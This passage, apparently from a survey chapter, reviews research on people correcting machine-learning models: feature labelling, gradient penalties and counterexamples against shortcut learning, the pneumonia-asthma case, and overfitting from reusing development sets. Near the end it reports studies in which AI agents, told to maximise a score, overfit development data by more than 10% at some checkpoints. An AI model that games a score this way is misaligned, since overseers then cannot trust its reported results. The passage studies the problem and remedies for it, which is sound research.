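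The researchers used a support vector machine, an algorithm that weights each word so that the gap between two classes is as wide as possible. They multiplied the counts of relevant words by ten before training. In a two-word example from the paper, the words' weights are equal in size at first, but after the multiplication the relevant word's weight is ten times the other's.

The next table gives F1 scores for classifiers that used uncertainty sampling, with and without people's judgements about words.

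| Topic | 7 documents, labels only | 7 documents, labels and words | 22 documents, labels only | 22 documents, labels and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

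For cars and motorcycles, an advantage of 0.25 shrinks to 0.02 once the classifier has 22 labelled documents. Hurricane Mitch is the clear exception. The collection also covers Hurricane George, and reports on both share words such as "storm" and "damage". A person knows at once that the name "Mitch" matters, but the algorithm has to learn this from examples of a rare topic.

The experiment stopped at 42 labelled documents, so it supports claims only about the start of training. The researchers collected people's judgements beforehand and replayed them whenever the algorithm queried a word. This let them repeat each run many times, but it left out people's reactions to a changing model. In 2007, Raghavan and Allan developed the approach further in *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*, again for cases where labelled data are scarce.

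### Ideal words and ordinary people's words

Many studies of feature labelling use an "oracle", a program that picks the best words by looking at all the labels. It sets an upper limit, since no real person has that information. In *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues tested the same algorithms with an oracle's words and with words from 43 people who had no background in machine learning.

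Each participant had twelve minutes to read 24 messages, six each from newsgroups about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Participants highlighted whatever they thought was typical of a newsgroup. They could choose phrases, punctuation or words from separate parts of a message, including features the classifier did not yet have.

Das and colleagues compared several ways of using feature labels. One of Raghavan and Allan's methods creates an artificial document that contains only the labelled word and assigns it to the class the word indicates. Das and colleagues' own algorithm trains a small logistic regression for each new message and gives more weight to training messages that resemble it. Feature labels change how this resemblance is measured, so if the new message contains words that people have linked to medicine, training messages about medicine get more weight.

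Wu and colleagues report that the words from real people improved the classifiers less than the oracle's did, and that some algorithms that used them did worse than algorithms that ignored them. Das and colleagues, describing their own results, write that feature labels "consistently" improved performance. Both accounts can be true if Das and colleagues mean their own algorithm, compared with and without the labels, which seems likely from the context.

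The algorithms that did worse were semi-supervised, meaning they also learned from unlabelled messages. Das and colleagues found that unlabelled messages sometimes lowered accuracy even when no one had labelled any features, so part of the loss may come from the unlabelled data. In methods such as user co-training, which use people's words to guess labels for those messages, a badly chosen word can also produce many wrong labels.

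### EluciDebug against plain labelling

Kulesza, Burnett and their co-authors compared feature feedback with instance labelling in a user study of EluciDebug. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier had to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, and it started with five labelled examples of each and 1,185 unlabelled messages. Forty participants used the full EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

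| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| Word weights adjusted | 18.3 | – |
| F1 with a short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the short word list, EluciDebug users got a better classifier than the labelling group with fewer actions, and each action raised F1 by about twice as much (0.34 against 0.16 percentage points). But the short list put the labelling group at a disadvantage, because it limited them to ten words, which the software chose again after each label. EluciDebug users also started with ten, the words with the highest information gain, but they could add as many as they liked and finished with about 36.

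When the researchers retrained the classifiers afterwards on every word in the labelled messages, the ranking reversed. This is arguably the fairer comparison for someone with half an hour and plenty of messages to label, because text classifiers often use most or all of the available words. The retraining used only people's message labels, not their changes to words. With all the words included, the EluciDebug group's labels alone produced a score of 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 that the same people reached with labels and word edits on a short list of words. It remains unknown whether their edits would have improved a classifier that used all the words.

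The last row of the table shows how well people understood the classifier. After the task, participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and explained how a classifier trained on those three would sort twelve others. A researcher graded their reasons without knowing which group each participant was in. EluciDebug users scored 52% higher. About three-quarters of the difference came from recognising words that influence the classifier but have no obvious link to the topic (6.8 points out of 8, against 2.8).

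This advantage may come partly from the test's design, because only the EluciDebug group received a display of the important words for the new task. Some of the difference may reflect the ability to read that display, which is useful but narrower than understanding how the classifier works. Neither group grasped that the relative size of the folders also affects predictions, with average scores of 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on that part.

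### How far to trust the person

The amount of training data explains much of the disagreement among these studies. With seven labelled documents and thousands of words, an algorithm has little evidence for preferring one word to another, so it gives a little weight to many of them. A person can tell it which words matter. Raghavan and colleagues found that the best number of words grew with the number of labelled documents, and that with 1,000 documents the full vocabulary gave better results than any shorter list. The labelling group in the EluciDebug study had enough examples for the algorithm to find useful words without help.

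All of these classifiers also started with no information about English. A current language model already associates "goalie" with hockey, so the gains from 2006 to 2015 may not carry over to systems built on one. People could still add information where a word has a private or local meaning, such as a project name.

The quality of people's choices also matters. People pick words that mean something to them, but classifiers often rely on words that don't. In the Raghavan study, "ct" was a strong sign of an earnings report, but one participant dismissed it because she didn't know it stood for "cents". She realised this only when she read the documents, which suggests that people should judge words in context. A meaningful word can also mislead. One student in the 2007 study asked whether the computer could tell "resumé" from "resume", since only the first has to do with job applications.

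The harm from a bad feature choice depends on how much weight the algorithm gives it. With a fixed prior count, enough labelled data will eventually outweigh a person's choice, whether it was right or wrong. In EluciDebug, the choice keeps its influence permanently. If a user raises the hockey bar for a word that is just as common in baseball messages, further labelling won't remove the error. She has to notice it and lower the bar or use the undo button.

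A developer can decide how much weight to give a person's choice of words by trying several levels and keeping the one that works best on a labelled development set. Das and colleagues did this for most of the algorithms they compared. They used 100 labelled messages when the words came from the oracle but only 24 when they came from real people, because an ordinary user would not label more. Some of the gap between ideal and real feedback may therefore come from poorer tuning. This problem is hard to avoid because people's knowledge of words is most useful when there are few labels, which is also when there is the least evidence about how far to trust it.

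## Can a person correct the reasons behind a single prediction?

A person who removes the word "thanks" from an email classifier removes it for every message. Removing a feature is harder with photographs, because the same pixel may show a dog in one picture and snow in the next. Teso and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow behind the dog, as there often was in the wolf pictures the classifier learned from. No single feature represents snow, so the user can't delete it, but she can point to the snow in this photograph.

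Explanatory interactive learning uses such corrections. The software shows a local explanation of a single prediction, usually by highlighting the words or pixels that counted most. The person marks the highlighted parts that should not count, and the software uses those marks to retrain the model. It can do this by adding a penalty to the loss or by adding examples to the dataset.

### A penalty on the gradient

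Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, explain a prediction by its input gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if each feature changed slightly. The person's marks form a table A, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. An entry is 1 if the feature should not count for that instance, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises this loss:

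L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term rewards right answers. yₙₖ is 1 if instance n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
- The second term rewards right reasons. It takes the gradient for feature j of instance n and multiplies it by the person's mark, so unmarked features add nothing. A marked feature with a large gradient adds a lot.
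- The third term is a standard penalty on large parameters, which discourages overfitting.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Developers often tune such numbers on a development set, but that set may contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a λ₁ that makes the first two terms similar in size. They penalise irrelevant features and don't reward relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be.

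Suppose the bank uses a logistic regression in which living in district P has a weight of −4. The model gives applicant C, who lives there and earns 64,000, a 4% chance of approval. With two classes, the gradient in the second term is (1 − 2p) × w, where p is the probability of approval and w is the feature's weight. If the loan officer marks the district as irrelevant for C, the penalty is (0.92 × −4)², or about 13.5, before multiplication by λ₁. Moving the weight to zero removes the penalty and raises C's chance of approval to 69%.

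The officer marked one applicant, but the model has only one weight for the district, so changing it from −4 to 0 multiplies the odds of approval by about 55 for everyone who lives there. The penalty for C also disappears at a weight of −0.82, because the model then gives C exactly a 50% chance of approval. At that weight, the district would still count against all its residents. Marking several residents with different incomes prevents this, since the model can't give all of them a 50% chance at once.

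Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, planting a spurious correlation by adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. A small neural network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieved on ordinary digits.

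### Copies with the irrelevant part changed

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn the person's marks into training data. Their method, CAIPI, also works for classifiers that have no gradients. Each round has five steps:

1. The software picks an instance, as in active learning.
2. The model predicts its class, and a program called LIME explains the prediction. LIME creates many altered versions of the instance, records the model's answers and fits a small linear model to them. The largest weights show which parts counted.
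3. The person checks the result. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not count.
4. For each marked part, the software makes one or more copies of the instance, changes that part at random or swaps in another value, and keeps the label.
5. The copies join the training set, and the algorithm trains again.

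Teso and Kersting call the copies counterexamples, because they break the link between the marked part and the label.

CAIPI lets users mark features only when the prediction is right, so the officer could not use it to mark the district for applicant C, whom the model wrongly refuses. She would have to start with an applicant the model rightly approves, such as one from district Q who also earns 64,000. If the explanation lists the district, she marks it, and CAIPI creates copies of this applicant in other districts, all labelled "approve". The copies in district P contradict the clause that excludes that district. In the earlier dataset, 161 such copies would be enough to remove the clause. These copies are not real borrowers, so the correction depends entirely on the officer's judgement.

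Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with planted patches like those Ross and colleagues used. A neural network's test accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample for every training image. With more counterexamples per image, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty on the same data.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared these two methods and four others in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). Besides planted patches, they used ISIC19, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Some contain coloured patches that correlate with the diagnosis, although no researcher planted them.

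| Test accuracy (%) | No correction | Gradient penalty | Counterexamples | Trained without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Ross and colleagues | 55 | about 96 | – | 96 |
| Clothing, Teso and Kersting | 48 | 85 | 82, or over 85 with more copies | – |
| Digits, Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| Clothing, Friedrich and colleagues | 58.3 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Skin lesions, Friedrich and colleagues | 88.4 | 88.1 | 87.5 | – |

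Both methods undo nearly all the damage from planted patches, but none of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin lesions. Planted patches are an easy case because the researchers know where they are and design the test images so that a model relying on them will fail. In the skin photographs, the explanations of a model trained with the gradient penalty pointed to dark corners, another possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about. A model that stops using one wrong reason may start using another. Finding the new one is useful because the person can then mark it too.

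Work on counterexamples has continued, for example in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

### How far one mark reaches

In the logistic regression, a mark on one applicant has to affect others, because the model uses the same weight for all of them. A neural network also uses the same weights for every picture, but its gradient for a given pixel can be small in one picture and large in another. A correction on one picture may therefore affect other pictures or only that one.

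Ross and colleagues tested this with tiny coloured images that fitted two rules equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without feedback, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, the network switched to the other rule for the unmarked images as well. Only 50 marked images were needed if every training batch included some, because the penalty for relying on marked pixels has no effect in a batch without marks. Over a wide range of intermediate numbers of marked images, the network used a mixture of both rules.

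On the planted patches, Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen marks were enough for the gradient penalty, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

Ross and colleagues could see the mixture of rules because they computed gradients for 1,000 test images. A person using CAIPI sees one new instance per round. If the model's explanation for that instance looks right, she can't tell whether the model has stopped using the wrong reason everywhere or only for images like the one she marked.

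The user's general impression of the model is not much help either. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people correct the boxes that a simulated system drew around objects in photographs. The system's accuracy stayed constant, but participants thought it was getting worse. In two further experiments, people adjusted lists of words that indicated the topic of a text. Accuracy again stayed constant, but participants thought it was improving.

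People may also read too much into a local explanation. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people drew many conclusions that went beyond what the explanation covered, especially when it showed which features mattered in one case. The tool therefore shows users which questions an explanation can answer, and it can direct them to a different explanation for the rest.

Some tools let the person correct something broader than one prediction. FIND, which Teso and colleagues describe, collects explanations from the whole training set into word clouds, one for each internal feature a text classifier has learned. The person can switch off a feature whose words are irrelevant to the task. Clarify tests a phrase against many labelled images, and other systems let people edit a surrogate tree for the entire model.

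### When the explanation is wrong

Correcting the reasons behind a prediction depends on the explanation showing what the model used. A surrogate explanation is faithful if it usually gives the same output as the model it explains, and LIME's linear model only has to be faithful near one instance. A highlighted picture has no output to compare, so researchers have to check its faithfulness indirectly.

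Ross and colleagues joined records about flowers to records about breast cancer and trained a network on the combined data. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it was relying on them. The input gradients revealed this, but LIME listed only one important feature, which came from the cancer records. A person who saw only LIME's explanation would not have known there was anything to correct.

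Training on an explanation can also make it a worse guide. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly explanations highlighted the patches, before and after correction with the gradient penalty:

| Patch score (%) | Input gradients, before | Input gradients, after | LIME, before | LIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 23.1 | 0.0 | 59.8 | 32.1 |
| Skin lesions | 33.2 | 16.6 | 63.6 | 58.9 |

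In relative terms, the score falls most for input gradients, the kind of explanation that the penalty acts on. It falls to zero for the digits and by half for the skin lesions. For the digits, LIME's remaining highlights are probably misleading, because accuracy had fully recovered on images with random patches. A person who trusted them would keep correcting a fault that was already gone. For the skin lesions, accuracy hardly changed, so it doesn't show which explanation is closer to the truth. Friedrich and colleagues count the lower scores for the lesions as an improvement in the model's reasons, but the scores are weak evidence when the explanations disagree so much.

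Even a faithful highlight can be ambiguous. In an example from Teso and colleagues, the highlight covers a red sports car, and the prediction might depend on the colour, on the type of car or on there being a car at all. A person who marks the car as irrelevant rejects all of these at once.

People seem to believe the explanations they are shown. Teso and Kersting gave 17 students a questionnaire about a model that was learning a simple rule. The predictions were the same each time. Without explanations, 35% of the students thought the model had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when they didn't. Believing explanations is sensible if they are faithful, but misleading ones would presumably have persuaded the students just as well.

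### Correcting a stated belief in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, and a person can reply in the same way. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, describe an earlier system that gave the wrong answer when asked whether a whale has a belly button. When the user told it that mammals have belly buttons, it combined this with its stored knowledge that whales are mammals and corrected its answer. But the user couldn't see what the system had relied on and had to guess which fact to supply.

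MERCURIE shows the reasons behind its predictions. Its task is to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For instance, bigger waves make it more likely that ocean erosion will shrink the rocks. A language model writes a graph of events in which each link shows that one event helps or hurts another. The feedback points out a fault in the graph, such as two events that repeat each other, but doesn't have to include a solution. A second model uses the question, the graph and the feedback to write a better graph. The first model doesn't change, so it may make the same mistake on the next question.

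With feedback, the average number of repeated events per graph fell from 2.11 to 1.25. Madaan and colleagues also report that corrected graphs raised accuracy on the task by at least 1.2 percentage points over a classifier that received no graph. On two of the three sets of questions, the uncorrected graphs already raised accuracy by 0.5 points and correcting them added another 0.7 and 1.0, so the benefit of the feedback itself was quite small.

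These results come from 2021 language models. Current models can write out their reasoning step by step, but a person still has to find the faulty step before correcting it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time when the reasoning was shown as an interactive graph and 66.1% when it was shown as ordinary text. The experiment was about finding errors, and correcting a written step helps only if the model's answer depends on that step.

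### Who made the marks

All four papers used simulated feedback to train or correct a model. Ross and colleagues set the marks themselves. Teso and Kersting used a program that always marked the right parts, and the 17 students in their study didn't correct anything. Friedrich and colleagues derived their marks from the known positions of the patches. Madaan and colleagues had two people judge 100 graphs, but checking them was so demanding that the researchers used a simple rule to generate the feedback for their main experiments.

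Two recent papers instead study real people without a real model. One is by Honeycutt and colleagues. In the other, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people checked the boxes that a fictitious classifier had placed around faces in blurred photographs. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. In the first of two experiments, their final boxes covered 76% of the correct area on average, with 88% for easy photographs and 62% for hard ones. Coverage was higher when the original box was right (80%) than when it was wrong (69%). Whether the classifier's mistakes came early or late made little difference.

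None of these six papers shows people correcting a model's explanations and the model learning from those corrections. The earlier EluciDebug study comes closest. Its participants adjusted the word weights that an email classifier showed them, but the classifier was a simple model whose weights they could change directly.

The simulations give some idea of how much imprecise marks would matter. When the marks covered only part of each patch in the digit images, the gradient penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, against 19.9 with complete marks. The gain from counterexamples fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because the rest of the patch remained in every copy. If people's marks are about as imprecise as the boxes in the face experiment, the gradient penalty looks like the safer choice. This comparison is rough because the participants in that experiment marked the regions that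 should count, while both methods need marks on the regions that should not.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary marks, which should not help. CDEP, one of the other four methods, still gained 17.8 points on the digits, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct marks. A rise in accuracy after a correction therefore does not by itself show that the person's marks caused it.

Some shortcuts can be corrected without anyone marking anything. Ross and colleagues trained a network on the digits with planted squares, then trained a second with a penalty for relying on whatever the first had relied on most. The second network matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary digits. They suggest producing several networks this way and letting an expert choose the one with the best reasons, so that she compares whole models instead of correcting individual predictions.

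## Why can a model be corrected case by case and still be wrong overall?

Correcting cases one at a time works badly when a model's errors are rare and have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 new people apply to the bank, which still refuses everyone in district P. Of the 100 who live there, 40 earn at least 50,000, and 30 of those 40 would repay a loan. If the rule is right about everyone else, it makes 30 errors and is 97% accurate.

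The loan officer checks 20 decisions at random. The chance that all 20 are right is about 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so she will more likely than not conclude that the rule works. She has a 34% chance of finding exactly one error, which wouldn't look like a pattern, and a 12% chance of finding two or more.

Suppose she finds one and relabels it. Even if retraining makes the model approve that applicant, it can still refuse the other 29. If she checked applicants in random order, she would need to check 969 on average to find all 30.

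Deleting the district clause corrects all 30 errors at once. It also approves the ten people who earn enough but would not repay:

| | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants approved | Accuracy, all 1,000 | Accuracy, the 40 in district P who earn enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 30 | 0 | 97% | 25% |
| One case corrected | 29 | 0 | 97.1% | 27.5% |
| Clause deleted | 0 | 10 | 99% | 75% |

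Accuracy rises to 99%, but the bank now makes ten bad loans that it used to avoid. If a bad loan costs the bank more than three times what it loses by refusing a good applicant, the new rule costs it more overall despite being more accurate. And if the officer sees one of the ten defaults and restores the clause in response, the 30 old errors return.

These figures support the 2026 warning by Chen and colleagues that a global misalignment is easy to miss when checking cases one at a time, at least when it affects only 3% of cases. If the rule were wrong about 30% of applicants, a sample of 20 would contain about six errors, and the officer might well notice that they all came from the same district.

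### Correct labels and a dangerous rule

Relabelling doesn't help when every label is already correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, inferred that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

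Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for these patients, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Caruana and colleagues present this explanation as fact, while other accounts are more cautious. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from a conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the doctors thought it was "probably" a true pattern. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) states that researchers "suspect" earlier care was the reason.

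A made-up example shows why checking cases could not reveal the problem. Suppose 11% of patients died, but only 5% of those with asthma, thanks to intensive care. Without hospital admission, 25% of the asthma patients would have died. A model that gives them a 5% risk agrees with the records, and each label correctly states whether the patient survived. But to decide who can safely go home, the hospital needs the 25% figure, which is not in the records.

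A test set from the same hospitals doesn't reveal the problem either. Its patients with asthma also went to intensive care, so learning the asthma rule improves a model's score. Removing the rule would probably lower test accuracy slightly while making the model safer to use.

Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair a neural network with this fault: retrain it without the asthma patients, remove the asthma feature, or relabel every asthma patient as having died. The third would replace correct labels with false ones, and they call it unfortunate because it confuses care with death. The project could have used any of these repairs, but it rejected the neural networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment.

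The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to positive or zero.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the original datasets. It gives each feature its own risk curve, which a person can redraw. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. On the other 4,352 patients, the readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The high AUC did not reveal that the model might have the direction of three risk factors wrong.

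### A rising score on the screen

Sometimes the person sees how each change affects the whole model, but the number she sees is misleading. Wu and colleagues studied this in 2019 by having participants decide which words a classifier should use to sort film reviews into positive and negative.

In the first of two studies, 100 crowdworkers judged whether each of 56 words was relevant. For each word, they saw ten short excerpts from reviews and two performance scores, one for a model that used the word and one for a model that didn't. There was no actual model, and the researchers had invented the scores so that emotional words got bad scores as often as good ones. For "amazing", the crowdworkers saw a score of 52 with the word and 94 without it.

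The researchers then fitted a formula to the answers:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 × ΔS + 3.464 × |P| − 0.621 × ΔS × |P|

ΔS is the difference between the two scores. |P| is the word's polarity, which is how strongly positive or negative a dictionary rates it. The researchers rescaled both to make them comparable. Polarity has about three times the weight of the score, so people relied mainly on their own sense of the word. The last term means that the score mattered most for neutral words. People took longer to decide when polarity and score disagreed.

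The second study used a real model. Its 25 participants were researchers and students who had taken a machine-learning course or built models themselves. For each person, the software trained a random forest on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. The participant then judged the 56 words with the highest information gain. Whenever the participant called a word irrelevant, the software removed it and retrained the model before showing the next word. The screen now showed real F1 scores, measured on a development set of 100 reviews. The researchers kept a test set of 2,500 reviews for the end.

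| Average F1 score | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, 100 reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set, 2,500 reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The participants had good reason to think they were improving the model, but it got no better at judging new reviews. Its score on the test set fell, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). Even when a participant's model ended with a higher test score, the score rose and fell along the way, and the researchers found nothing that predicted who would succeed.

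The statistics published by Wu and colleagues are not quite consistent. They report an average change of −0.011, a standard deviation of 0.019 and a confidence interval that includes zero. For 25 people, however, that average and standard deviation imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero. If the average and standard deviation are right, the evidence of harm is stronger than the paper's test suggests. The paper reports no significant effect, yet its discussion says that practitioners "degraded" the model. It is safer to conclude only that editing brought no reliable benefit, because the study doesn't prove that it did harm.

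The participants also had little room to improve anything, because they could only keep or remove words, and the 56 words were the most informative in the training data. On average, they removed 28.

### 97,200 simulated editors

To see whether the result depended on the set-up, Wu and colleagues replaced the people with a program. It proposed changes to the features and accepted or rejected each one, and it stopped after 1,000 rejections in a row. They varied six things and ran every combination 100 times, which gave 97,200 runs:

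- **Reason for accepting a change:** the word's polarity, the development score, or a mixture based on the practitioners' answers.
- **Kind of change:** deleting features, replacing a word with phrases that contain it, or working through the misclassified documents one at a time.
- **Data:** film reviews, tweets, or emails that might be spam.
- **Amount of data:** 500, 1,000 or 5,000 documents, with four-fifths for training and one-fifth for the development set.
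- **Algorithm:** logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest.
- **Regularisation:** four levels of this setting, which limits how closely the model can fit its training data.

On average, none of the three reasons for accepting a change had a significant effect on test F1. Editing helped with 500 documents, had no clear effect with 1,000 and hurt with 5,000, which fits the earlier findings that feature feedback is most useful when labels are few. With so many runs, even a tiny average effect can be statistically significant. With 5,000 documents, the changes in F1 had a standard deviation of only about 0.009. Wu and colleagues also found that the amount of data affected the final F1 much more than editing did, so a person's time may be better spent on labelling.

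Models with very strong regularisation were another exception. Editing improved them, but they were so restricted that they remained worse than ordinary unedited models.

The simulations don't fully agree with the study of practitioners. Simulated editing helped slightly with film reviews (p = 0.044) but with no other kind of data, and it helped when the amount of data was 500. The practitioners also worked with film reviews, 400 for training and 100 for development, but their average test score fell. The simulation program may have imitated a person poorly. It measured polarity with a dictionary that ignores context and rates "Oscar" as neutral, although the word can be high praise in a film review.

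Wu and colleagues blame the lack of improvement on local decisions. Their evidence is indirect, because none of their experiments compared a group that saw the whole model with a group that saw single words. They expected fixing one document at a time, the most local strategy, to do worst, but it did no worse than the others.

They also state that their findings may not apply beyond choosing features for text classification. The participants were working on somebody else's problem and saw no explanation of how the model worked, and the software applied every decision in full. A system that treated the decisions as uncertain advice might do better. The algorithms predate current language models, so the results are weak evidence about correcting those models.

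### Why the development score rises

The gap between the two F1 scores comes from reusing the same development set. In a set of 100 reviews, each review accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. Suppose ten words make no real difference to the model, but removing any one of them happens to raise or lower the number of correctly classified development reviews by one, with equal probability. A person who keeps only the removals that raise the score will keep about five, and if their effects add up, her development accuracy will rise by about five points. On average, those removals will not improve accuracy on new reviews.

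Any single participant's rise could have been luck, because accuracy measured on 100 reviews typically varies by about four points from sample to sample. But each participant had a different random development set, so luck should have cancelled out across 25 people. Accuracy rose consistently on these sets without a matching rise on the test set, which suggests that the participants' choices had fitted the development sets. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, point out that once a person acts on results from a development set, that set effectively becomes another training set.

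Following the score may not fully explain the rise. Only about 14 of each participant's 28 removals agreed with the score on the screen, and about 13 would have agreed by chance. The practitioners also rated the score's importance at 1.96 out of 5.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that accuracy on held-out data is a fair estimate only if the model is independent of those data. A person who chooses each new version of the model after seeing how the last one scored on those data removes this independence.

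Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard formula for how large the gap can get. Let M be the number of different models the person could end up with, in a list fixed before she sees any development results, and let n be the number of instances in the development set. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of every one of these models on the development set differs from its true accuracy by no more than:

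√( ln(2M / δ) / 2n )

Fifty-six decisions to keep or remove a word can produce 2⁵⁶ different word lists. With δ = 0.05 and 100 reviews, the formula allows a gap of 46 percentage points, so it rules out almost nothing. With 5,000 reviews, the largest gap it allows is 6.5 points.

These are worst cases, and in practice people often reuse held-out data with little harm. Models were 3 to 15% less accurate on a new test set for the image collection CIFAR-10 than on the old one, and 11 to 14% less accurate on a new one for ImageNet, another image collection. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy fell mainly because the new images differed from the old ones, not because researchers had overfitted the old test sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of runs that tuned algorithm settings automatically.

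Bertran and colleagues studied AI agents that develop models on their own. They suggest that reusing the development set usually does little harm because successful changes tend to be short and general, such as a familiar choice of architecture. A second agent that had never seen the development set could largely reproduce the results from a description of the first agent's strategy in 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A list of 28 deleted words is much more specific than such a strategy.

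Agents can overfit too. When Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the development data and told them to maximise the score whatever the consequences, at 38 of 102 checkpoints the development result was over 10% better than the result on fresh data. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which agents chose their final entry by its development score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure somewhat overstates the effect of overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours entries that scored well on the test by chance.

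### Fresh test data and less informative scores

The simplest remedy is to save the test set for the end. This shows how much overfitting has occurred, though it doesn't prevent it. Without their 2,500 test reviews, Wu and colleagues would have reported a gain of 0.04. They note that some interactive tools have no development set, so people fit their changes to the test data without any sign of a problem. The same thing happens if someone goes back to editing after a disappointing test result.

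Software can also reveal less each time a person checks a change. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that compares the model's results on the training set and the held-out set. If the results are close, the person learns only that. If not, she gets a score with random noise added. Wu and colleagues suggest building a similar method into interactive tools.

Bertran and colleagues go further and tell the agent only whether its latest model beats the previous best. Across eight datasets, agents given this yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. The feedback also limits how far a model's score on the development data can differ from its score on new data, because few sequences of answers are possible. With 5,000 development instances, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the limit was 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement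 and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 instances, the same calculation gives 17 and 33 points, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who has labelled only a few dozen emails.

### Not counting the same evidence twice

A person's feedback can cause overfitting even if she never sees a development score. If a tool shows her what the model has learned from the training data, she may just repeat it, and the tool may count the repetition as new evidence. Suppose a model that predicts product ratings estimates a 70% chance that a certain word matters. The person sees this figure, has no opinion of her own and agrees. If the tool treats her 70% as independent evidence, it combines the two estimates and arrives at 84%, although her answer added no information.

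Daee and colleagues correct for this with a user model, a set of assumptions about how the person arrived at her answer. They assume that she starts from the probability on the screen, s, and combines it with her own knowledge by the rules of probability to get her reply, r. The software works backwards to find what she added:

A = (r / s) / ( r / s + (1 − r) / (1 − s) )

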